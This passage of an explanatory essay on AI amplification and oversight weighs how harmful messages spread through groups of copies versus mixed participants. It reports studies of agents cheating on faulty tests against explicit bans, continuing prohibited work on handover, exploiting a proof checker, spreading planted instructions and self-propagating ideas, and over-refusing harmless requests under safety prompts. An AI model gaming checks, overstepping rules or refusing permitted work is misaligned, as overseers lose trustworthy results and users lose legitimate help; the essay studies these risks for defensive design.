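3. Continue until every piece scores below A. Since A is the score of the simplest harmful message, none of these pieces can be harmful.
4. The simplest message that can harm the whole group now scores higher than A. Use the group as a single participant in a larger group, and repeat until harmful messages are too complex for anyone to find.

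To check the lift manufacturer's submission, one participant might ask whether the document behind a pointer gives a failure rate, and another might compare that rate with the city's records. Neither would read the whole page containing the planted message. Participants could divide even a single sentence this way. One might know only that it makes a claim about a lift, while others see individual words and answer questions about them.

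To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a question at random. He could use many methods, but half the time he invents some larger question and picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with question Q, then

complexity of Q = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits.

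A subquestion is simpler than the original when many questions lead to it. Suppose 1,000 equally likely questions, about access, staffing, insurance and so on, all lead to "How often is this lift out of service?", and each question has 16 subquestions. Christiano takes a subquestion half the time, so each of the 1,000 questions contributes 1/32 of its own probability to that subquestion. The subquestion is therefore at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as likely as any one of them, and about 5 bits simpler. If only one question leads to it, the subquestion is guaranteed only 1/32 of that question's probability and may be no simpler.

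The protection therefore comes from removing context. Whoever reads a subquestion should not be able to guess its purpose, because otherwise an attacker who controls the original question would keep too much control over the subquestions. But the wheelchair user in the tree needed that context. She could have corrected the claim about lifts if she had known why somebody was asking about maintenance costs.

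Christiano is sure this definition of complexity is not the right one, and hopes for a better one. He is more confident that developers could test the simplest questions directly. He estimates that one person writing a random question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. If they deliberately searched for harmful messages, he expects they would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A small team could therefore do the equivalent of testing 100 million random questions. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no harmful message and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he doesn't know at what point between them the assumption becomes unsafe.

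### Two kinds of overseer

Security amplification requires a low-bandwidth overseer, who can see only small inputs from a limited set and must pass everything else along unread. Saunders points out that readers of Christiano's work often picture a high-bandwidth overseer instead, someone who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads as much as the time allows.

Saunders equates a set of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ inputs with about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. The word counts are generous because they work out to only about 2.7 bits per word. At five bits per word, the range would be about 5 to 20 words.

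Once the set of inputs is limited, developers could in principle record the person's response to every input and use the resulting table in the person's place. At 30 seconds an entry, a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 400 working years, which a large company could afford, but nobody could write one with 10³⁰ entries. Saunders uses such tables to test what to expect of low-bandwidth overseers. If a task seems impossible for any number of these tables used together, it is also impossible for the overseers.

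The table would also change what it means to choose a participant, because Hugh would not have to write it alone. Different people could write the entries and check one another's work, and fixing an error in one entry would fix it throughout the tree. But each entry could draw on only a few words of the problem, so many of the differences between people would have no effect.

Christiano accepts that participants would lose abilities, such as translating from French. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the quality of translation falls, and after enough rounds of amplification the group may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He hopes the group could still learn to use outside experts safely, by treating what they say as information to be handled with caution.

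People disagree about how much would be lost. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. A debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend the claim about the ears by describing lines, until the judge settles the dispute by looking at a single pixel. Christiano found that the honest debater could win quite easily. A reader of Saunders's post replied that this works only when people can explain how they tell things apart. Most people can distinguish two similar faces without knowing which features they rely on.

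The wheelchair user's warning, "Lifts fail one day in twenty, so four-lift journeys often fail", has 11 words and fits through the channel, but the fault records and her experience of which stations strand people do not. Saunders concludes that, with a tree of low-bandwidth overseers, people would first have to work out explicit rules of reasoning, and the AI system would learn those rules instead of learning to reason from people. Understanding this made him more nervous about the approach.

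### Objections to splitting everything

Harmless answers can combine into a harmful plan. Suppose one participant answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What would be best according to those wants?" Neither has read anything dangerous, but together they have told the system to pursue an approximate description of someone's values as hard as it can. A prudent person might not notice the problem. Christiano thinks participants would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that nobody understands this yet.

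Some harmful arguments might also remain convincing when split into parts. If an argument wrongly convinces Hugh, he can look at a summary of the steps that convinced him and check each one separately. But a wrong argument might have a convincing summary, a convincing summary of that summary, and so on. Christiano struggles to think of a plausible example, and is unsure whether an argument that passed every such check should be called harmful.

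Security amplification removes vulnerabilities that come from the person, but an AI imitation may have others that arose during training. Christiano later added a note to his proposal accepting that this way of splitting questions cannot work on its own, although he still finds the basic approach plausible.

Readers of Saunders's post discussed a compromise in which a high-bandwidth tree would be used only once, to design the rules for a low-bandwidth one. One reader objected that a corrupted tree might hide a harmful message in its design and corrupt the people who checked it. Another answered that the first tree could be much smaller. A tree of 10¹⁵ copies might avoid harmful messages even if a tree of 10²⁰ would almost certainly encounter one. Nobody knows whether either number is realistic.

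### Cheating among AI agents

Nobody has measured how a harmful message spreads among copies of one person, but researchers have watched AI agents copy one another's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests could be passed only with a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade attempts to get round the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this ban to make its program pass.

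Of the agents who worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of their programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so most of these teams were monocultures. The 94% rate gives a q of 0.94, which is close to what one would expect from copies of one person.

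In the teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no bad example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, stating that programs would count as accepted if they passed the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents who worked alone cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that passes. Permission cannot explain why agents copied rejected cheats.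 A tree that stores answers for reuse may therefore need to delete bad ones, since marking them as wrong leaves the method visible. Vaid did not test whether deletion would work.

Cheating could carry over to new problems. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Giving each copy a fresh start, as HCH does, may therefore remove much of this effect.

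Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

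With six readers and a q of 0.44, kq would be about 2.6, but the share of cheats grew by a factor of only about 1.4 per round. A quarter of the agents were planted to stay honest and could not be persuaded, and neighbouring cheaters often had the same readers. Copying accounts for only part of the growth. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the risk depends heavily on the question.

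Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, and 82% cheated if the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted. When one teammate had cheated in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. A note inside the record had almost no effect, as 78 of 84 agents cheated with it and 81 of 84 without it. The wheelchair user's objection might likewise do little good as a remark attached to an answer that the group has already approved.

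One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is encouraging for groups that use it, but all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A model that resists this kind of cheat may still repeat a misleading argument about a transit plan.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between starting bad behaviour and continuing it. On normal tasks, agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases, depending on the model. When they took over work in which another agent had already begun something prohibited, they did so in 40% to 95% of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful result directly. A relay involves many such handovers,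 but the researchers generated the unsafe work themselves and did not test whether it would spread further.

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows that a shared store of answers can determine which ones spread. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents trying to prove mathematical statements shared a library that automatically kept every proof the checker accepted. After one agent found a flaw in the checker, others came across its false proofs while looking for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that the group had honestly solved 37 problems by then and got false proofs accepted for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the false proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no way to stop the spread. Once the flaw was known, false proofs passed the checker most easily, so the library favoured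 them.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an incident outside the laboratory in which agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson notes, however, that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

### Messages that ask to be passed on

Vaid's agents copied a cheat because it helped with their own task. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether agents would also adopt and pass on ideas unrelated to their work. They put the threshold for spread at 1/p meetings per agent, where p is the chance of passing the idea on in one meeting. This is equivalent to requiring that kq exceed 1. Agents who had added the idea to their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for it to spread. Those who had saved it only in other files passed it on in 17% of meetings and would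 need about six.

Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Susceptibility differed greatly between models, and general ability did not predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in these tests, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the ideas less, mostly because they lost track of them while working.

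A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 new texts against agents with this warning, and none got further than the first agent. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the idea. But the successful texts were easy to recognise because they all contained an explicit request to pass them on. Participants in an amplification tree would repeat a plausible false argument about lifts without any such request, because passing on answers is their job.

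### Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents where a few participants write most of the posts, is the closest thing to a large-scale test of open exchange. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents, which post, comment and vote in sub-forums organized by topic.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts written up to March 2026, after removing a large spam campaign. They found around 2,000 attempts to start a self-spreading idea, by about 400 authors. None of these attempts clearly spread from agent to agent. In each group of similar posts, one or a few agents had written nearly all of them, and new posts soon ceased when those agents stopped. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) likewise traces no viral episode to a clearly autonomous agent. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built their own small version of the forum, unrelated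 posts diluted the ideas and the agents were more suspicious of what they read.

Harmful content was still common. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study that classified 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful. That category is much broader than messages that turn their readers against a group. The paper also cites evidence that agents mostly broadcast and seldom answer one another, so a forum can contain a lot of harmful content that hardly spreads.

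*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that hostile early posts led to more conflict in later replies in the same discussion, although agents usually withdrew before a quarrel escalated. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but most of those replies were neutral, and the study found little sign that negativity spread from one day to the next. Both results can be true if hostile posts raise the share of hostile replies from a low level.

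These results are only mildly reassuring for amplification. Agents on Moltbook have no common task and little reason to rely on one another's posts, so a harmful message competes for attention with everything else on the forum. In an amplification group, participants read an answer because they need it to write their own. Vaid's agents were in that position, and most copied what they read.

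## Balancing variety against contagion

Most of Vaid's agents ran on the same model, so nearly all of them were prone to the same cheats. A group of different people should fail together less often, but it is also more likely to include somebody who will fall for a harmful message.

### One participant or all of them

Suppose a harmful message has a 1% chance of convincing any given person, and a group of 100 reads it. If they are all ideal copies of Hugh, it convinces either all of them or none. If they are different people who react independently, the chance that all 100 resist is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one falls for it is about 63%.

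| | 100 copies of one person | 100 independent people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one falls for it | 1% | 63% |
| More than half fall for it | 1% | Practically zero |
| All fall for it | 1% | Practically zero |
| Average number affected | 1 | 1 |

Both groups lose the same number of members on average, but the copies usually lose nobody and occasionally lose everybody, while the mixed group usually loses at most two.

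Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm one affected participant can do. If the group votes on where to put lifts, one dishonest vote rarely matters, and the mixed group is far safer. If every participant can read the manufacturers' confidential bids and send messages outside the group, one dishonest participant is enough to leak them, and the copies are 63 times less likely to do so. The person who writes the final answer has a 1% risk of being affected whoever else is in the group, unless the others filter what reaches that person.

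Whether a message spreads also depends on how many people read each post. In the kq model, q is 1% in the mixed group, so each affected participant needs more than 100 new readers to keep the message spreading. A participant in the ten-level tree exchanges messages with at most eleven others, but a popular forum thread can easily have several hundred readers.

The risk to the mixed group also grows over time. Suppose 100 unrelated messages arrive over a year, each with the same 1% chance of fooling any given person. There is a 63% chance that at least one will fool the copies, and it would fool all of them at once. In the mixed group, each message fools about one more member, which the group can survive if developers notice and replace the affected members. If nobody notices, about 63 of its 100 members will have been fooled by the end of the year, leaving honest members in the minority.

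### Readers who react alike

These figures for the mixed group assume that people react independently, but some messages, such as a credible threat against the reader's family, would work on most people. Suppose one message in 200 convinces 90% of its readers, and each of the others convinces about 0.55%. The average is still 1%. The chance that a message convinces at least one of 100 different people drops from 63% to 43%, but the chance that it convinces more than half of them rises from practically zero to 0.5%. Using different people instead of copies therefore only halves the risk that most participants are convinced.

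Variety protects less against an attacker than against random failure, as Cowan (2003) warned in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a post to a security mailing list. If two different systems each fail at random 1% of the time, they fail together only 0.01% of the time. But Cowan estimated that an intelligent adversary can defeat both with roughly twice the effort of defeating one. Running both also costs the defender about twice as much. Similarly, a lift manufacturer who wants to mislead two different reviewers can write a separate appeal to each.

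An affected participant can do this work for the attacker. If she writes twenty versions of a message, each with an independent 1% chance of convincing a given colleague, the chance that the colleague is convinced rises to about 18%. Ten new readers are then enough to keep the message spreading, whereas the original version needed more than 100. She may do even better if she knows what worries each colleague.

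AI imitations of different people may be less independent than the people themselves. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten honest agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. These were forecasting mistakes, but a text that exploits a quirk of the model could likewise affect all of the model's imitations.

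Giving the imitations different roles may not help much. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), assigned roles made agents change their beliefs more often, but mostly back and forth. Mixing different models shifted the group's consensus much further. A simulated community that runs on one model may therefore respond to harmful messages more like 100 copies of one person than like 100 different people.

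### Mixed rice fields

Farmers face a similar problem with plant disease. Rice Today describes large field experiments that Zhu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2000. They planted glutinous rice, which is valuable but vulnerable to the fungal disease blast, among rows of a resistant hybrid. Blast became 94% less severe, and the glutinous rice yielded 89% more. Farmers in Yunnan, China, soon used the method on 100,000 hectares.

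Varied resistance was only part of the reason for the protection. In *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) report that the glutinous plants were 35 to 40 cm taller than the hybrids, and their tops stayed drier in the mixture. At 8 a.m., the air around them was saturated on 20 days in fields of glutinous rice alone and on about two days in mixed fields. Dew covered 84% of their leaf area in the unmixed fields and 36% in the mixed ones. Drier leaves probably accounted for a substantial part of the protection.

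Blast in Yunnan was also an unusually favourable case. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies of plants and animals. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other species. Natural populations showed no consistent relationship, possibly because parasites attack the most common types most. This increases diversity, so a diverse population may be one that parasites have already hit hard. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* reports no significant link between diversity and epidemic size, the closest equivalent to losing the whole group.

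Mixing varieties can lose more yield than it saves when disease is rare. Song (2024) combined 1,255 observations of rice mixtures. Hybrid rice yielded 8% less in a mixture than alone where there was no blast disease, and 6% more where blast was everywhere. If the effect changes steadily between these extremes, mixing raises the hybrid's yield only when more than about 57% of the crop would otherwise be diseased.

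The comparison with people fails in three ways. Breeders test varieties for resistance before they mix them, but nobody can test who will resist a message that doesn't exist yet. Someone whose argument fails can try another immediately, while a fungus that lands on a resistant plant can't change its approach, although it may evolve to overcome the resistance over the years. And a resistant row of rice can block the fungus without depriving other plants of anything they need from one another, but participants in amplification have to read their neighbours' answers to do their own work.

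In the trials, the farmers wanted the vulnerable rice for its value, and resistant rice growing beside it protected it. A group could likewise include someone with rare knowledge who is easily persuaded, provided the people who read her answers are harder to persuade.

### The software monoculture debate

In 2003, when nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, security experts argued about whether this was dangerous. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) explained that spare machines protect a network against random faults, because another machine can take over. Spares do not protect against a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, if they all have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues argued that a network needs different kinds of machine to protect against worms. Extra copies of Hugh are like identical spares because they all share his flaws.

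In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange, Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. He pointed out that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as they can just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. He also doubted that real networks were so uniform, and in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (Aucsmith, 2003) he questioned what it means for computers to run "essentially the same software".

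Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the original report, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) noted that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and defences. He added that a company with two systems needs more expertise, and that one system run expertly is safer than two run less expertly. Two systems are also little better than one at limiting the damage, and they give attackers two ways in, which is the effect shown by the 63% in the table.

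Copies of Hugh are more alike than computers with the same operating system, so the Storm worm example is only slightly reassuring about them. The point about expertise applies better, because developers who have only one person to protect can spend their whole testing budget on finding the messages that affect him.

*Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that a monoculture attracts attackers because one success is worth so much. If a tree of Hughs advised a whole country, attackers would have a strong reason to study Hugh. The column also notes that diversity cannot protect what all computers must share, such as the rules by which they exchange data. Similarly, the members of any amplification group are ready to rely on one another's answers, and a message can exploit that however different the members are.

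### A different colleague, honest or dishonest

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured both the protection and the exposure in one experiment. Three AI agents answered hard mathematics problems, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. Two always ran on Llama-3.1-70B. The third was another Llama-3.1-70B agent, an honest gpt-oss-120b agent, or a gpt-oss-120b agent instructed to argue for a wrong answer.

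| Third member | Honest agents' answers that changed in the first revision | Share of changes that ended in a wrong answer | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 12% | 89% | 42% |
| Different and honest | 42% | 35% | 71% |
| Different and dishonest | 44% | 90% | 22% |

The agents changed their answers far more often when the dishonest member was present, so changes that ended in a wrong answer rose from 11% of all answers to about 40%. The share of changes that ended in a wrong answer doesn't reflect this harm, because it was 90% with the dishonest member and 89% without it.

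This affects how much trust a newcomer needs. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the probability of dishonesty at which adding a newcomer stops being worthwhile by dividing the gain from an honest newcomer by the sum of that gain and the loss from a dishonest one. Measured by the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer, the gain is 53.9 points and the loss is 0.9, so the threshold is 98%. Final accuracy is a better measure because it reflects how many answers end up wrong, and it gives a gain of 29 points, a loss of 20 and a threshold of about 59%. Even that may be too high, since gpt-oss-120b is probably better at mathematics and some of the gain may come from its ability.

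Including a different model also helped when one of the Llama copies was already dishonest. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents had answered correctly at the start. With three honest copies, at least one agent ended up wrong on 14% of these problems. Making one copy dishonest raised this to 31%, and replacing one of the two remaining honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent reduced it to 6%. The gpt-oss-120b agent was one of the two agents counted in the 6%, so that figure partly reflects its own steadiness. Still, the result supports putting someone different next to each participant, especially where developers suspect that a harmful message has already got in.

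### What caution costs

Participants can also protect themselves by being suspicious, but a suspicious colleague may refuse reasonable requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this trade-off in a simulated research laboratory run by seven AI agents. The researchers planted a malicious instruction with one agent and counted the runs in which it caused no accident. In a separate test, they gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how often the agents complied.

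They tried two kinds of defence. One was a written safety instruction, and the other was a false memory of having dealt safely with a different malicious message. The passive version of each taught agents to refuse, and the active version also taught them to warn others. The averages for five models were:

| Defence | Runs without an accident | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
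| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive memory | 83% | 88% |
| Active memory | 90% | 88% |

The instructions made agents safer but much less likely to accept harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o had no accidents with the active instruction, but it accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. The false memories had almost no effect on acceptance on average. No defence worked for every model, and GPT-3.5 had more accidents with either instruction than with none.

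Peigné and colleagues tested 2024 models against simple attacks, and all the agents in a run shared one model, so the experiment cannot show how a mixed group would do. Their measure of cooperation is narrow but relevant here. If the wheelchair user asks the budget team for last year's lift fault records, her request is odd but harmless, and a team that refuses it will repeat the mistake about riders who cannot climb stairs. For hired people, the closest equivalent to a false memory would be a practice exercise with a harmful message, which may work better than a general warning to distrust one another.

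### Keeping groups apart

Separating participants limits how far a message can travel and doesn't make anyone more suspicious, but the separation has to be fairly complete. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 AI agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents spent ten rounds reading only their own earlier replies.

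The agents' opinions became more alike even when they worked alone, losing 44% of their variance on average. In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variance than the same agents working alone. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. One network consisted of close-knit communities with few links between them, but this did not reliably keep opinions apart. The models were small, and because the topics had no right answers, the study measured lost variety, not lost accuracy. Still, the results suggest that a few links between groups may be enough to undo much of the separation.

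Suppose 100 independent people work in groups that have no contact until each group has finished. Everyone reads the same message and has a 1% chance of being convinced by it, and one convinced member eventually wins over the rest of her group.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing a given group | Chance of losing at least one group | Chance of losing most groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
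| Five groups of 20 | 18% | 63% | 4.5% |
| 25 groups of four | 4% | 63% | Practically zero |

Smaller groups reduce the risk of contagion, but each group knows less. If only five of the 100 people have experience of broken lifts, developers can put one of them in each of five groups. With 25 smaller groups, at least 20 will have nobody who thinks of the problem. It may therefore be sensible to have as many groups as there are people with the rarest knowledge the question needs. Developers would have to know what that knowledge is, and selection rules can only partly ensure that they do.

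Somebody then has to read material from every group to compare their conclusions. A narrow channel does less harm here than it would between all participants, because each group can discuss the question in full before sending out a short list of claims and sources. Such a list has room for the exact warning about four-lift journeys, but not for a long, carefully built argument for sabotage.

### Rewording, waiting and checking

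Developers could also have someone restate each report in different words before other groups read it. This would probably break a message that depends on an exact phrase, but it would do much less against a persuasive argument, which survives retelling. The malicious instruction in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory spread even though the agents seldom passed it on word for word. Participants in online discussions of HCH have suggested that the most durable harmful patterns would look like ordinary human nature taken to extremes, because readers would restore whatever a retelling left out. For example, a frightening story may become frightening again when an anxious person retells it.

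Rewording also loses information, and whoever does it has to read the original. An AI imitation could do the rewording and then be reset, so that it retains nothing it read. The author could check that the new version keeps her meaning, though a dishonest author might keep rejecting versions until one restores the harmful part.

Delayed sharing gives developers time to notice trouble. Suppose each affected participant convinces two others on the following day and nobody after that, and developers notice the problem after four days. By then, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 participants are affected. If the forum holds every post for two days, the message spreads for only two rounds in that time and affects seven. But a delay helps only if someone is looking for problems. Fadel and colleagues tested three sets of instructions for preserving different opinions, and these mostly postponed the loss of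 those opinions by about one round without preventing it. A delay also slows honest corrections, so the wheelchair user and the maintenance engineer would need most of a week for an exchange that now takes an afternoon.

Separate checkers read finished answers but take no part in the discussion. They should only be able to accept or reject an answer, so that a checker who falls for a message can let it through but cannot pass it on to other readers herself. A checker who is a copy of the writer will fall for whatever convinced the writer, while a different person whose reactions are independent of the writer's still has only a 1% risk of falling for it.

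However, checking at the end may come too late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of AI agents in which one planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised it. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In amplification, the first split of a question serves as the plan, so checkers should see the proposed subquestions before anyone starts answering them.

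### Four designs compared

The one-person tree in this comparison uses security amplification, which limits each copy to reading small pieces. In the other three designs, participants can read whole documents.

| Design | Errors caught | Spread allowed | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person tree with narrow channels | Chance errors, but few shared ones | Few messages fit, but one that works on Hugh works on every copy | High, because nobody sees a whole page |
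| Mixed tree | Those that the person above or a checker recognises | Along a branch, until somebody resists | Moderate, because knowledge gets stuck in branches |
| Open forum | Any that some reader notices and explains | To everyone who opens the thread, in many versions | Low, apart from the reading time |
| Separate small groups | Those that differ between groups, if they compare reasons | Within a group, unless its report carries the message out | Moderate, because work is repeated and some groups lack specialists |

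The mixed tree is safer than it may look. Suppose a message at the lowest level has to convince nine more people to reach the top. Even if each has a 50% chance of being convinced, the message gets there only about 0.2% of the time. In a tree of ideal copies without narrow channels, a message that convinces the first copy also convinces the other nine. But in the mixed tree, the wheelchair user's warning must pass through the same nine people to reach the final answer, and each may drop it for honest reasons.

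For work that divides into exact pieces, such as the lemmas of a proof, the one-person tree loses little, and a computer program can catch many of the errors that copies share. An open forum suits questions where the material comes from trusted sources, the participants have little power to act, and the main danger is overlooking something. The transit plan has several interested parties and depends on scattered experience, so separate groups seem the best choice for it, at least until somebody tests the four designs against one another.

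A less secure design may also be worth using for a limited time. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggests that a tree whose participants read freely could serve as a stopgap for limited tasks, if developers can tell how far it will scale before it fails. The same could apply to a forum that runs for a week on one question and then closes, since a message that spreads slowly may not have time to reach many people.

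For example, one group could read all of the lift manufacturer's 300-page submission while the others work from the city's own records. The first group would report the manufacturer's failure rate and the page it comes from. If the other groups' figures differ from that rate, a checker from outside the groups would look up the page, compare it with the fault records, and report only which figure the records support.
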